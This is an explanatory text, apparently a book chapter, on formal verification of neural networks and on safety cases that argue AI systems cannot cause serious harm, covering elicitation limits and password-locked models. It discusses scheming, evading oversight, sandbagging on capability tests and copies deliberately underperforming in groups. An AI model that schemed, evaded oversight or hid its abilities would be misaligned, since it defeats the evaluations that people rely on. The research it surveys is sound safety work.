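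### Interval bounds for a neural network

An over-approximation of a neural network is easy to build, because the network is a fixed calculation and the analyst can replace each number in it with a range. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1.2. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts $y$ between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1, because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$. For $y$ to reach 2, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both have to be 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval calculation loses the connection between the two neurons, much as SLAM's first model lost the connection between the two "if" statements.

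The remedy is also similar, and here it is to split the range of $x$ at 0. For $x$ between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim. A split at 0.5 would not have worked, because on the part from −1 to 0.5, $h_1$ can reach 0.5 and $h_2$ can reach 1, so the bound is 1.5.

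### Merging and splitting neurons

Interval bounds keep every neuron but replace its exact value with a range. In 2020, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz applied the refinement loop to neural networks by making the network itself smaller. They merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's, and split them again when a violation in the smaller network does not occur in the original.

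Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the output $y$ never exceeds 7, where

$$a = \max(0,\, x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = a + b.$$

The neuron $c = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + 2x_2)$ uses the larger of $a$'s and $b$'s weights for each input, so it is never smaller than $a$ or $b$, and $2c$ is never smaller than $y$. But $2c$ reaches 8 when both inputs are 1, which violates the claim. The analyst feeds the same inputs into the original network and gets 3 + 3 = 6, so the violation is spurious. The analyst then splits $c$ back into $a$ and $b$, which are each at most 3, and this proves the claim. Merging saved no work with only two neurons, but it does in a large network if most of the merged neurons never have to be split.

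More recent versions combine merging with interval bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar ranges, replacing them with one range that covers them all. It proves that if the smaller network satisfies the claim for every input, so does the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merging and refinement to prove that certain features of an input, such as some of an image's pixels, are enough to determine the network's answer as long as the other features stay within a given range.

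### How large a network can be

An annual competition shows the range of problems that verification tools attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,618 problems in 30 sets, with networks of very different sizes.

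| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | the drone settles into a stable state from a given region |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | the estimate stays in an expected range for given sensor readings |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range leaves the label unchanged |
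| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | the car in the image appears at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changing between one pixel and all 150,528 leaves the label unchanged |

These are the sizes of the networks in the organizers' test problems. A tool that runs out of time gets no points for that problem, so a network may be on the list even if no one has proved anything about it.

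The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The road-image networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a tool has a small input space to split into cases. The vision transformers have 3,072 inputs and use the same type of design as today's language models. Their designers gave them only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and the networks label about 60 percent of images correctly. For comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

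The winning tool in both years, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases, as in the two-neuron example. NNV first samples inputs to look for a violation, then tries a loose over-approximation, and moves to tighter and finally exact calculations if the loose one fails. A team at Stony Brook University took second place in 2026 with a tool it had built in two months using the AI coding program Claude Code. Good verifiers are evidently becoming easier to build, but they can have bugs too, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer while awarding 10 for a right one.

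All the properties in the table are narrow. For example, a proof that small pixel changes don't alter the label of one photograph of a dog covers only images close to that photograph. It doesn't show that the network recognizes dogs, or even that the label was correct.

### What the loop requires

The loop can't start without a precise statement of the bad outcome. For the networks in the competition, this is a set of inequalities between numbers. For drivers, it is a program that checks the order of function calls. Though small, these programs were hard to write at first. Ball, Levin and Rajamani recall a senior manager saying that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules" (the rules for calling Windows functions). Microsoft later trained ordinary engineers and summer interns to write the rules.

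The loop also needs a way to tell a spurious violation from a real one. For a neural network, someone can run it on the suspicious input. Some borderline cases remain because computers round numbers, so two programs that run the same network can disagree about an output very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions tolerated small deviations, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for finding a violation of it. In 2026 the organizers reran every reported violation in one fixed software environment and required the input to satisfy the problem's conditions exactly.

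For a physical machine, the engineer usually checks whether a violation is real by replaying it on a more detailed model, so the check can be no more reliable than that model. If the detailed model of a race car leaves out tire slip, a skid into the wall will look spurious, and the engineer will refine the coarse model to exclude a real danger.

The claim that a language model can't give serious help to someone building a biological weapon meets neither requirement. Nobody has defined "serious help" as a condition on the model's outputs that a computer could check. The same difficulty limits proofs about a model's performance based on its internal structure. Developers also can't check whether an alarming result is real by letting someone build the weapon, so they run further tests on safer tasks.

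## Arguing that an AI system is not capable of serious harm

A low score on a safe task is reassuring about a dangerous task only if an argument connects the two. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers were mostly relying, sometimes implicitly, on an *inability argument*, the argument that an AI system could not cause a given harm even without safeguards.

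Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain the inability argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail or has given up stealing. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. For an AI system, the argument has to hold in every realistic setting, even if the developer publishes the model and removes all its restrictions.

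A developer can test something close to the harmful activity, or try to show that the system lacks a skill the activity requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes both approaches. A realistic test of whether a model can manipulate people needs human participants, so a developer might instead test whether the model can plan strategically or work out what people believe.

The developer needs a *capability upper bound*, a level of performance that the system will not exceed under stated conditions of use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* includes this requirement in its definition of a capability evaluation, which must produce an upper limit on some measure of risk, such as how many backdoors, or hidden ways in, the model puts into a company's code each month.

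*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, so they have to use test results to look for the limit of those capabilities.

### A stand-in for every user

Testers can't observe everyone who will use a system or everything it will do for them, so they use stand-ins that they intend to be at least as dangerous. Redwood Research calls such a stand-in a "bounding adversary". A team of experts can stand in for malicious users. If the developer doesn't trust the model, testers can build a version meant to behave as badly as the model might after release.

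Let $r(u)$ be the harm that user $u$ could do with the system, and $r(b)$ the harm that the stand-in $b$ could do. The substitution is valid if

$$r(u) \le r(b) \quad \text{for every user } u.$$

The stand-in serves as the coarse model. It is a single adversary that replaces all the real ones and may err only by being more dangerous than they are. Engineers similarly replaced every route planner in the pursuit game with the most evasive one, whose plan a computer could work out from the equations. Testers have no such equations, so they have to search for the most harmful use by trial and error. If they miss it and a real user later finds it, the inequality is false, and their results will not show this.

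For human users, Redwood Research treats the inequality as a comparison of labor and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. The team can't outdo the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published methods as the terrorists and repeat its tests when better methods appear. This makes the inequality plausible, though a single attacker may find something the contractors missed.

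### Five premises

An inability argument reasons backward from the harm:

$$\text{harm is possible} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a listed method works} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the system can do the proxy task}.$$

If the system can't do the proxy task, then no listed method works and the harm is not possible. This reasoning is valid, so the argument's strength depends on its premises. Clymer and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues divide the premises differently, but both versions reduce to five. The table lists each premise with the condition it is meant to establish for applying a claim about a coarse model to a concrete system.

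| Premise | Condition for the transfer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The list of ways to cause the harm is complete | The coarse model includes every step | Judged |
| Anyone able to cause the harm could do the proxy task | The claim refers only to what the coarse model keeps | Judged, with some measurements of human performance |
| The test found the system's best performance | Prompts and tools belong under "for every" | Measured, but only from below |
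| The result still holds after later tools and training | The coarse model includes every starting state, here every later version of the system | Forecast, then measured again |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | None of the four, since this premise settles what counts as a bad outcome | Judged |

Nobody can prove any of these premises in the way that an engineer proves a tracking-error bound.

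### One claim from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case template for the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A developer would fill it in with results for a particular model. Each claim in the template rests on a more specific one, and each step down relies on an assumption. The table follows one path through these claims.

| Claim | What the step to the next claim assumes |
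|---|---|
| Releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Every attack is either conventional or novel |
| The system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards | The developer has picked the right combinations of attacker, method and target |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure | The test tasks and the pass mark reflect real attacks |
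| It cannot bring a non-expert up to an apprentice's score on a set of puzzles about finding such weaknesses | The way of running the test suits the risk |
| It cannot beat the apprentice's score in automated runs overseen by a person | The test brought out the system's full ability |
| It did not beat that score | None, since the test records and a second review support this directly |

The puzzles are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. They are easy to grade, so the claim in the last row is easy to check. Checking gets harder from the next row up, where the claim is about what the system cannot do rather than what it did not do.

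Automated runs measure what the system can do largely by itself, but the claim about the non-expert is about a person working with the system. A system that scores below an apprentice might still give a beginner enough help to score above one. Goemans and colleagues therefore provide for several kinds of test, including experiments in which people attempt the tasks with the system's help. They also want automated runs, because an attacker with some technical skill could get better results by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

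Three of the template's assumptions come with no supporting evidence. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is harmless because "novel" just means "not conventional". The second is that the proxy tasks are adequate as long as the choice of tasks and the pass mark are adequate. The third is that a test can understate a system's ability only if the testers were not thorough enough or the system deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. But even if thorough testers use the best available methods on a system that isn't sandbagging, someone could invent a method a year later that reveals more of its ability.

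### Attacks that nobody has listed

A developer can't test every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest ones first. If a system can't help a beginner with a simple attack, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI systems.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that human experts can list every threat an AI system might pose. AI systems learn from different material than people do, and a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that experts have missed. Goemans and colleagues add that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need government help to list the threats.

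Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will inevitably miss some methods, but argue that the testers only have to be "sufficiently competitive" with attackers at finding them. This is easier to argue for than a claim about all possible attacks, because it only compares two groups of people. It doesn't help if the AI system itself comes up with the method. For that case, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well the system can plan.

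The cyber template has a separate branch for novel attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack no one has thought of. The developer instead promises to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline if necessary. This branch is a claim about how fast the developer can react, and it would be needed even if the system had failed every test. Goemans and colleagues say it could fail because the harm could come too quickly, especially if the developer has published the model and can't recall the copies, or because a developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut a product down.

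Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrated this branch with invented figures in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In their example, the developer detects a new type of attack within 1 day, revises the safety case within another 5 and takes the system offline within 1 more, for a total of 7 days. The next premise is that no novel attack in the past caused more than $1 billion of damage in the 7 days after its detection, and the conclusion is that an attack that uses AI won't either. They doubt that detection would take only a day, since attackers try to avoid it and have sometimes exploited a weakness for a long time before anyone noticed. The comparison with past attacks is no stronger, because an AI system might speed attacks up.

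### Harm without the tested skill

A proxy task must be one that any system capable of causing the harm could also do. If the task is harder than causing the harm, a dangerous system could fail it. Clymer and colleagues suggest a fairly easy proxy for whether a system could support itself on the internet by making money and copying itself. Testers could check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that can't do that probably can't run a business, unless it can make money without signing up for anything.

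Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers who want to release a product have an incentive to choose tasks it does badly on. They suggest outside checks on the choice of tasks, and experiments that measure how well people of different skill levels do on them. Such experiments can calibrate the pass mark, although paid volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. They also admit that their template covers only whether a system makes attackers more skilled. A system could do serious damage by letting unskilled attackers work faster or attack more targets, and its scores on the tasks would not show this.

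Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on one assumption about which skills a system would need to cause severe harm. The case concerns *scheming*, in which a system secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming system could cause severe harm only if it could evade oversight as skillfully as the best humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then reported that the model did poorly on tests of both skills.

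If severe harm requires both skills, the developer only has to show that one is missing. If either would be enough, the developer has to rule out both, and if neither is necessary, the tests can't show that the system is incapable of severe harm. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires such a high level of stealth.

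DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need that much skill to commit sabotage. The reviewers reply by citing two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

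The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by that standard. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind could narrow its claim to harm that a system causes through a hidden plan. The safety case would then no longer cover one of the reviewers' scenarios, in which a coding agent needs only the ability to write code. The agent changes some server settings, a colleague approves the change without noticing the danger, and Google's cloud service fails.

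The comparison with employees also means that the safety case depends on oversight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says this arguably makes it a *control* argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent the harm. The paper considers a robotics company that wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write code. The company couldn't build on DeepMind's case because it would be buying the model without DeepMind's staff and monitoring, just as a tracking-error bound doesn't apply to a vehicle without its controller.

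### Improvements after release

An inability argument has to remain true for as long as people can use the system. During that time, users may write better *scaffolding*, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Users who have a copy of the model may also train it further. A system that keeps learning while in use might pick up the missing parts of a dangerous procedure. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and then works out steps it didn't know for making a biological weapon.

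Redwood Research suggests treating a changing situation as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation for each, much as an engineer derives a new tracking-error bound after replacing a controller. If a later test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can withdraw the model, as long as it has stayed on the developer's own servers. A developer can't withdraw a model that anyone can download, so it has to predict at the time of release what the whole research community will achieve with the model. Redwood Research doubts that any stand-in could represent what that community will achieve.

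Developers also weaken their own inability arguments by improving their products. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case observe that planning, creativity and situational awareness make a model more useful but also better at scheming. They recommend that a safety case state which observations would invalidate it.

### Several weak systems together

Testers usually examine one copy of a system, while a developer may run millions. Suppose that each of 10,000 copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

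$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Clymer and colleagues consider this formula too simple, partly because a developer who noticed a failed attempt would take precautions against the next one. The calculation still shows that an outcome can be very unlikely for any one copy but likely to occur at least once across all of them.

Copies of an AI system that work together could also do things that no single copy can. Clymer and colleagues mention thousands of systems sharing insights to develop a biological weapon, or launching cyberattacks at once so that the developer has no time to respond to the first. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case add that many copies inside a company, each with access to a few of its computers, might together reach nearly all of them. A coarse model of a single copy omits these joint actions, so it can't support a claim about the group.

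It would be very hard to train a thousand copies of an AI system to cooperate on a harmful task as a test of what they could do. Clymer and colleagues instead propose measuring how the quality of the systems' research changes as the number of copies grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They recognize that the systems might deliberately do worse in larger groups, and suggest checking a random sample of individual outputs for signs of this. A smooth trend up to 1,000 copies would be useful evidence, but it would not bound what a million could do.

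### How much risk remains

Even convincing test results leave some risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues don't attach a number to the phrase "no unacceptable risk" because they think a number would suggest more rigor than the methods can provide. They leave the decision about what is acceptable to others, since it also depends on the system's benefits.

If the argument doesn't state a limit on harm, readers may disagree about what it has shown. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so its reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The imaginary robotics company wanted to keep its losses below $10 million, so an argument that ruled out only losses above $1 billion would allow losses up to 100 times its limit.

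Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker could be in part of the cyber template. They used the claim that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within 7 days. This small fragment has seven parts: the three steps of detection, revision and shutdown, an assumption behind the evidence for each step, and the assumption that there are no delays between steps. If $p_i$ is the probability that part $i$ is true, and the claim holds whenever all seven are true, then

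$$P(\text{claim}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7} (1 - p_i).$$

Small probabilities add up here as they did for the 130 spheres around a person's joints. To be 95 percent sure of the claim, we need the doubts about its seven parts to add up to no more than 5 percent. That leaves about 0.7 percent for each part, so each needs a probability of about 99.3 percent. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives almost the same answer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that both methods assume the parts are independent, but only multiplication does.

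A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 50, each would need 99.9 percent confidence for the whole to reach about 95 percent. The fragment's illustrative figures were 60 percent for detection, 90 percent for revision and 80 percent for shutdown, with further doubts about the assumptions. Multiplying the confidences, including those for the assumptions, gave 20 percent for the claim. Adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative.

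They also asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of the template's eight listed objections was to be correct. The panel gave seven of them between 62 and 73 percent. The eighth, that a scheming model could get around the training meant to reveal its abilities, received 19 percent. The answers hardly changed when the panel repeated the exercise, but 50 copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. The panel also barely distinguished between the seven objections, so its figures are little help in deciding which to investigate first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the objections.

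Adding a relevant but slightly uncertain claim to a safety case lowers the final number in this calculation, so a careful case can look worse than a careless one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with several different lines of evidence. If two independent lines each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. For an inability argument, though, two sets of tests are hardly independent if both rely on the same methods for drawing out the model's best performance.

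They concluded that nobody yet knows whether a practical method could provide the confidence needed for the most serious harms. The reviewers of DeepMind's case tried a related method a year later but left numerical estimates out of their main text, because the estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they described DeepMind's tests as moderate evidence that the model did poorly on tasks like those tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same skills in real use.

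### Whether tests can set an upper limit

All of this assumes that the test found the system's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can establish that. A system that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, but a system that fails may have been given the wrong prompt, tools or training, and there is no principled way to tell whether a better approach exists. In their view, more thorough testing cannot overcome this.

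One example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. It initially succeeded in 5 percent of cases. With new scaffolding, the same model succeeded in 71 percent of cases on its first attempt, and in all of them when it could try repeatedly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) views the argument more favorably. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which accompanied the work of Goemans and colleagues, calls the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous, where the doubts about proxy tasks, pass marks and sandbagging matter more.

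A little notation shows where the two positions part. Let $s$ be the best score in the test, $s^*$ the best score that anyone will ever get from the system, and $T$ the score at which it becomes dangerous. The test shows only that $s \le s^*$. For the system to be safe, the undiscovered improvement has to be smaller than the margin:

$$s^* - s \;<\; T - s.$$

AISI's position relies on the right-hand side being large for a weak system. Clymer and colleagues likewise ask developers to demonstrate a wide "margin of safety", for instance by showing that a system fails even at much easier versions of a task. Barnett and Thiergart's objection concerns the left-hand side, which no test measures. If the danger level for GPT-4 Turbo had been 50 percent, the first result would have shown a margin of 45 percentage points, but the improvement would have been at least 66 points.

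Barnett and Thiergart are right that test results alone don't set an upper bound on a system's capabilities. A margin of safety relies on experience of how large the surprises usually are, like the 20 percent that programmers add to the longest running time they have measured. That experience can still justify a lot of confidence. Nobody seriously expects new scaffolding to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, capable of a catastrophe, although Clymer and colleagues find even that hard to rule out completely.

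Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, for misuse by people, testers don't need to find everything the system could do, only everything that attackers could get it to do. This is possible in principle if the testers are better than the attackers, perhaps because they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training. The developer then has to prevent theft of the model, since an attacker with a copy would have the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not the intelligence services of large countries, and that the evaluations of 2024 were extremely likely to miss important threats.

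They make no such concession for a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester knows how to bring out. Testers can compare themselves with terrorists by counting people and assessing their skills, but they have no similar way to check that they are better at using a model's abilities than the model is.

Both sides agree that the argument gets weaker as systems improve. Clymer and colleagues expected it to fail before AI could automate half of the economy's cognitive work, since a system that useful would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems, citing an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and situational awareness. AISI expects developers to then need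 arguments based on safeguards, but it expects those arguments will usually still depend on some claim about what the system cannot do.

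## Whether testing finds the most a model can do

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what a system can do, but a test score is only a lower bound. The score can serve as an upper bound if the testers have a large enough advantage over all later users to make up for any methods the testers miss. They might have more skill, access to a version of the model that never refuses a request, more computing power or better training data. The advantage also has to last, because computing gets cheaper and researchers keep publishing new methods.

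Developers use *elicitation* to mean trying to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. Any of these methods, or simply trying again, can miss something the model can do.

### Fifty failed attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. Suppose testers give a model 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 50 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

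$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model succeeds in at most 5.8 percent of attempts. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{100} = 1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975.$$

The true rate may be much lower than 5.8 percent, or zero. Testers can't tell from fifty failures whether a model is harmless or whether a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed with it. To limit the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts to 5 percent, with the same confidence, they would need 5,841 failures and no successes, or about 58 failures for each attempt the attacker can make.

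The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true of an average over many tasks. If a model always solves 58 tasks out of 1,000 and never solves the rest, its average is 5.8 percent, and extra attempts don't raise it. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can start over. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that someone who analyzes a program on their own computer can start over indefinitely, whereas a login page may lock the account after several failures.

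Attackers also learn from their failures, so a test that repeats identical attempts represents them poorly. Wei and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. It solved an average of 58 percent in a single attempt. They then tried to raise this score without outside help, using eight hours on one AI processor, which cost less than $36. In the most effective method, the model read its last failed attempt and revised its instructions before trying again. This raised the score by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point, a larger gain than plain repetition produced.

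### Requests that nobody has tried

Small changes in wording can change how well a model performs. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. Nobody can try every wording. Typical tests use hundreds or thousands of requests, while the public sends billions.

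Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate what the untested requests would do. For each test request, they calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer. They can do this even if the answer never appears, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they expect

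$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-c},$$

and they choose the constants $A$ and $c$ to fit the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The table shows how it works with invented numbers.

| Share of requests that do better | Probability of the harmful answer | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
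| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

The number of zeros in the middle column halves at each step, from 8 down to 1. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have missed the harmful answer, but someone who sent 100,000 requests would probably find a request that produces it at least 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only those with the highest probabilities.

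The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the errors were no more than one power of ten, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of more than 3,000. The average difference between forecast and truth was below 2 percentage points, so the largest misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their predictions of whether the best request would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75 percent of the time.

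These forecasts are useful warnings, but they are not upper bounds. Like conformal bounds in robotics, they assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only for increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of requests, and going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

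### More computing power and better software

To keep costs down, testers usually limit how many *tokens*, or word fragments, a model may process during a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports on tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their limits. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which almost any attacker could afford.

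A token limit may cause testers to underestimate newer models much more than older ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

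Testers could raise the budget until the score stops rising. On a set of medical questions, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off within the usual budget. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Even a plateau shows only that more of the same computing doesn't help. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may come from time limits or from software that handles long histories badly.

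OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official software lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI turned on two settings that keep the reasoning and summarize the old history, the score almost tripled and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

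*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests scaffolding that other models, most of them stronger, wrote to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder model saw 5 percent of the questions, and its scaffolding then had to work on a much larger hidden set. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant and cites an earlier result on software repair. Nobody retrained the models in any of these cases.

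| What changed | Model and task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that keep reasoning and summarize history | GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzle games | 13.3% to 38.3% |
| Scaffolding written by another model | GPT-5.4-mini, questions about beliefs | 49% to 91% |
| More thorough elicitation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software repair | 33% to 62.2% |
| Best instead of worst of three scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.7, harder assistant tasks | 28 points higher |

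Starace's 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect. It falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, most of the improvement came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, so the new score partly reflects the ability of whichever model wrote that code. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiment because it would have made it harder to tell how much of the danger came from the model itself. An attacker with a stronger, fully cooperative model would hardly need the weaker one. The result matters more if the stronger model refuses harmful requests but still writes general-purpose scaffolding.

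Other comparisons found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, switching between three scaffolds changed the success rates of two coding models by 0 to 8 points on 50 tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests this may be because developers now train models to search, recover from errors and decide when to stop, so scaffolding has less to add. If so, later scaffolding may bring fewer surprises in areas this training covers. But Starace had predicted smaller effects for more capable models, and the opposite happened within the Claude family on the harder tasks.

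Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that the same scaffold can help one model a lot and hinder another. Testers therefore can't rely on the typical gain measured on old models as a margin to add to a new model's score. At least one developer hadn't said what margin it used, only that it takes the uncertainty into account, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 25 percent for explaining how it allows for later improvements.

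### Retraining a model with a hidden skill

Prompts and scaffolding do not change the model itself. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a task and can bring out skills that no known prompt reveals. To measure how reliably fine-tuning does this, researchers need a model with a hidden skill whose level they already know.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as a model with 1 billion unless it received the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden skill this recovered.

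For tasks with long answers, such as coding and math, training on a single good example often recovered most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains less information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models locked from the start of training could also be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples.

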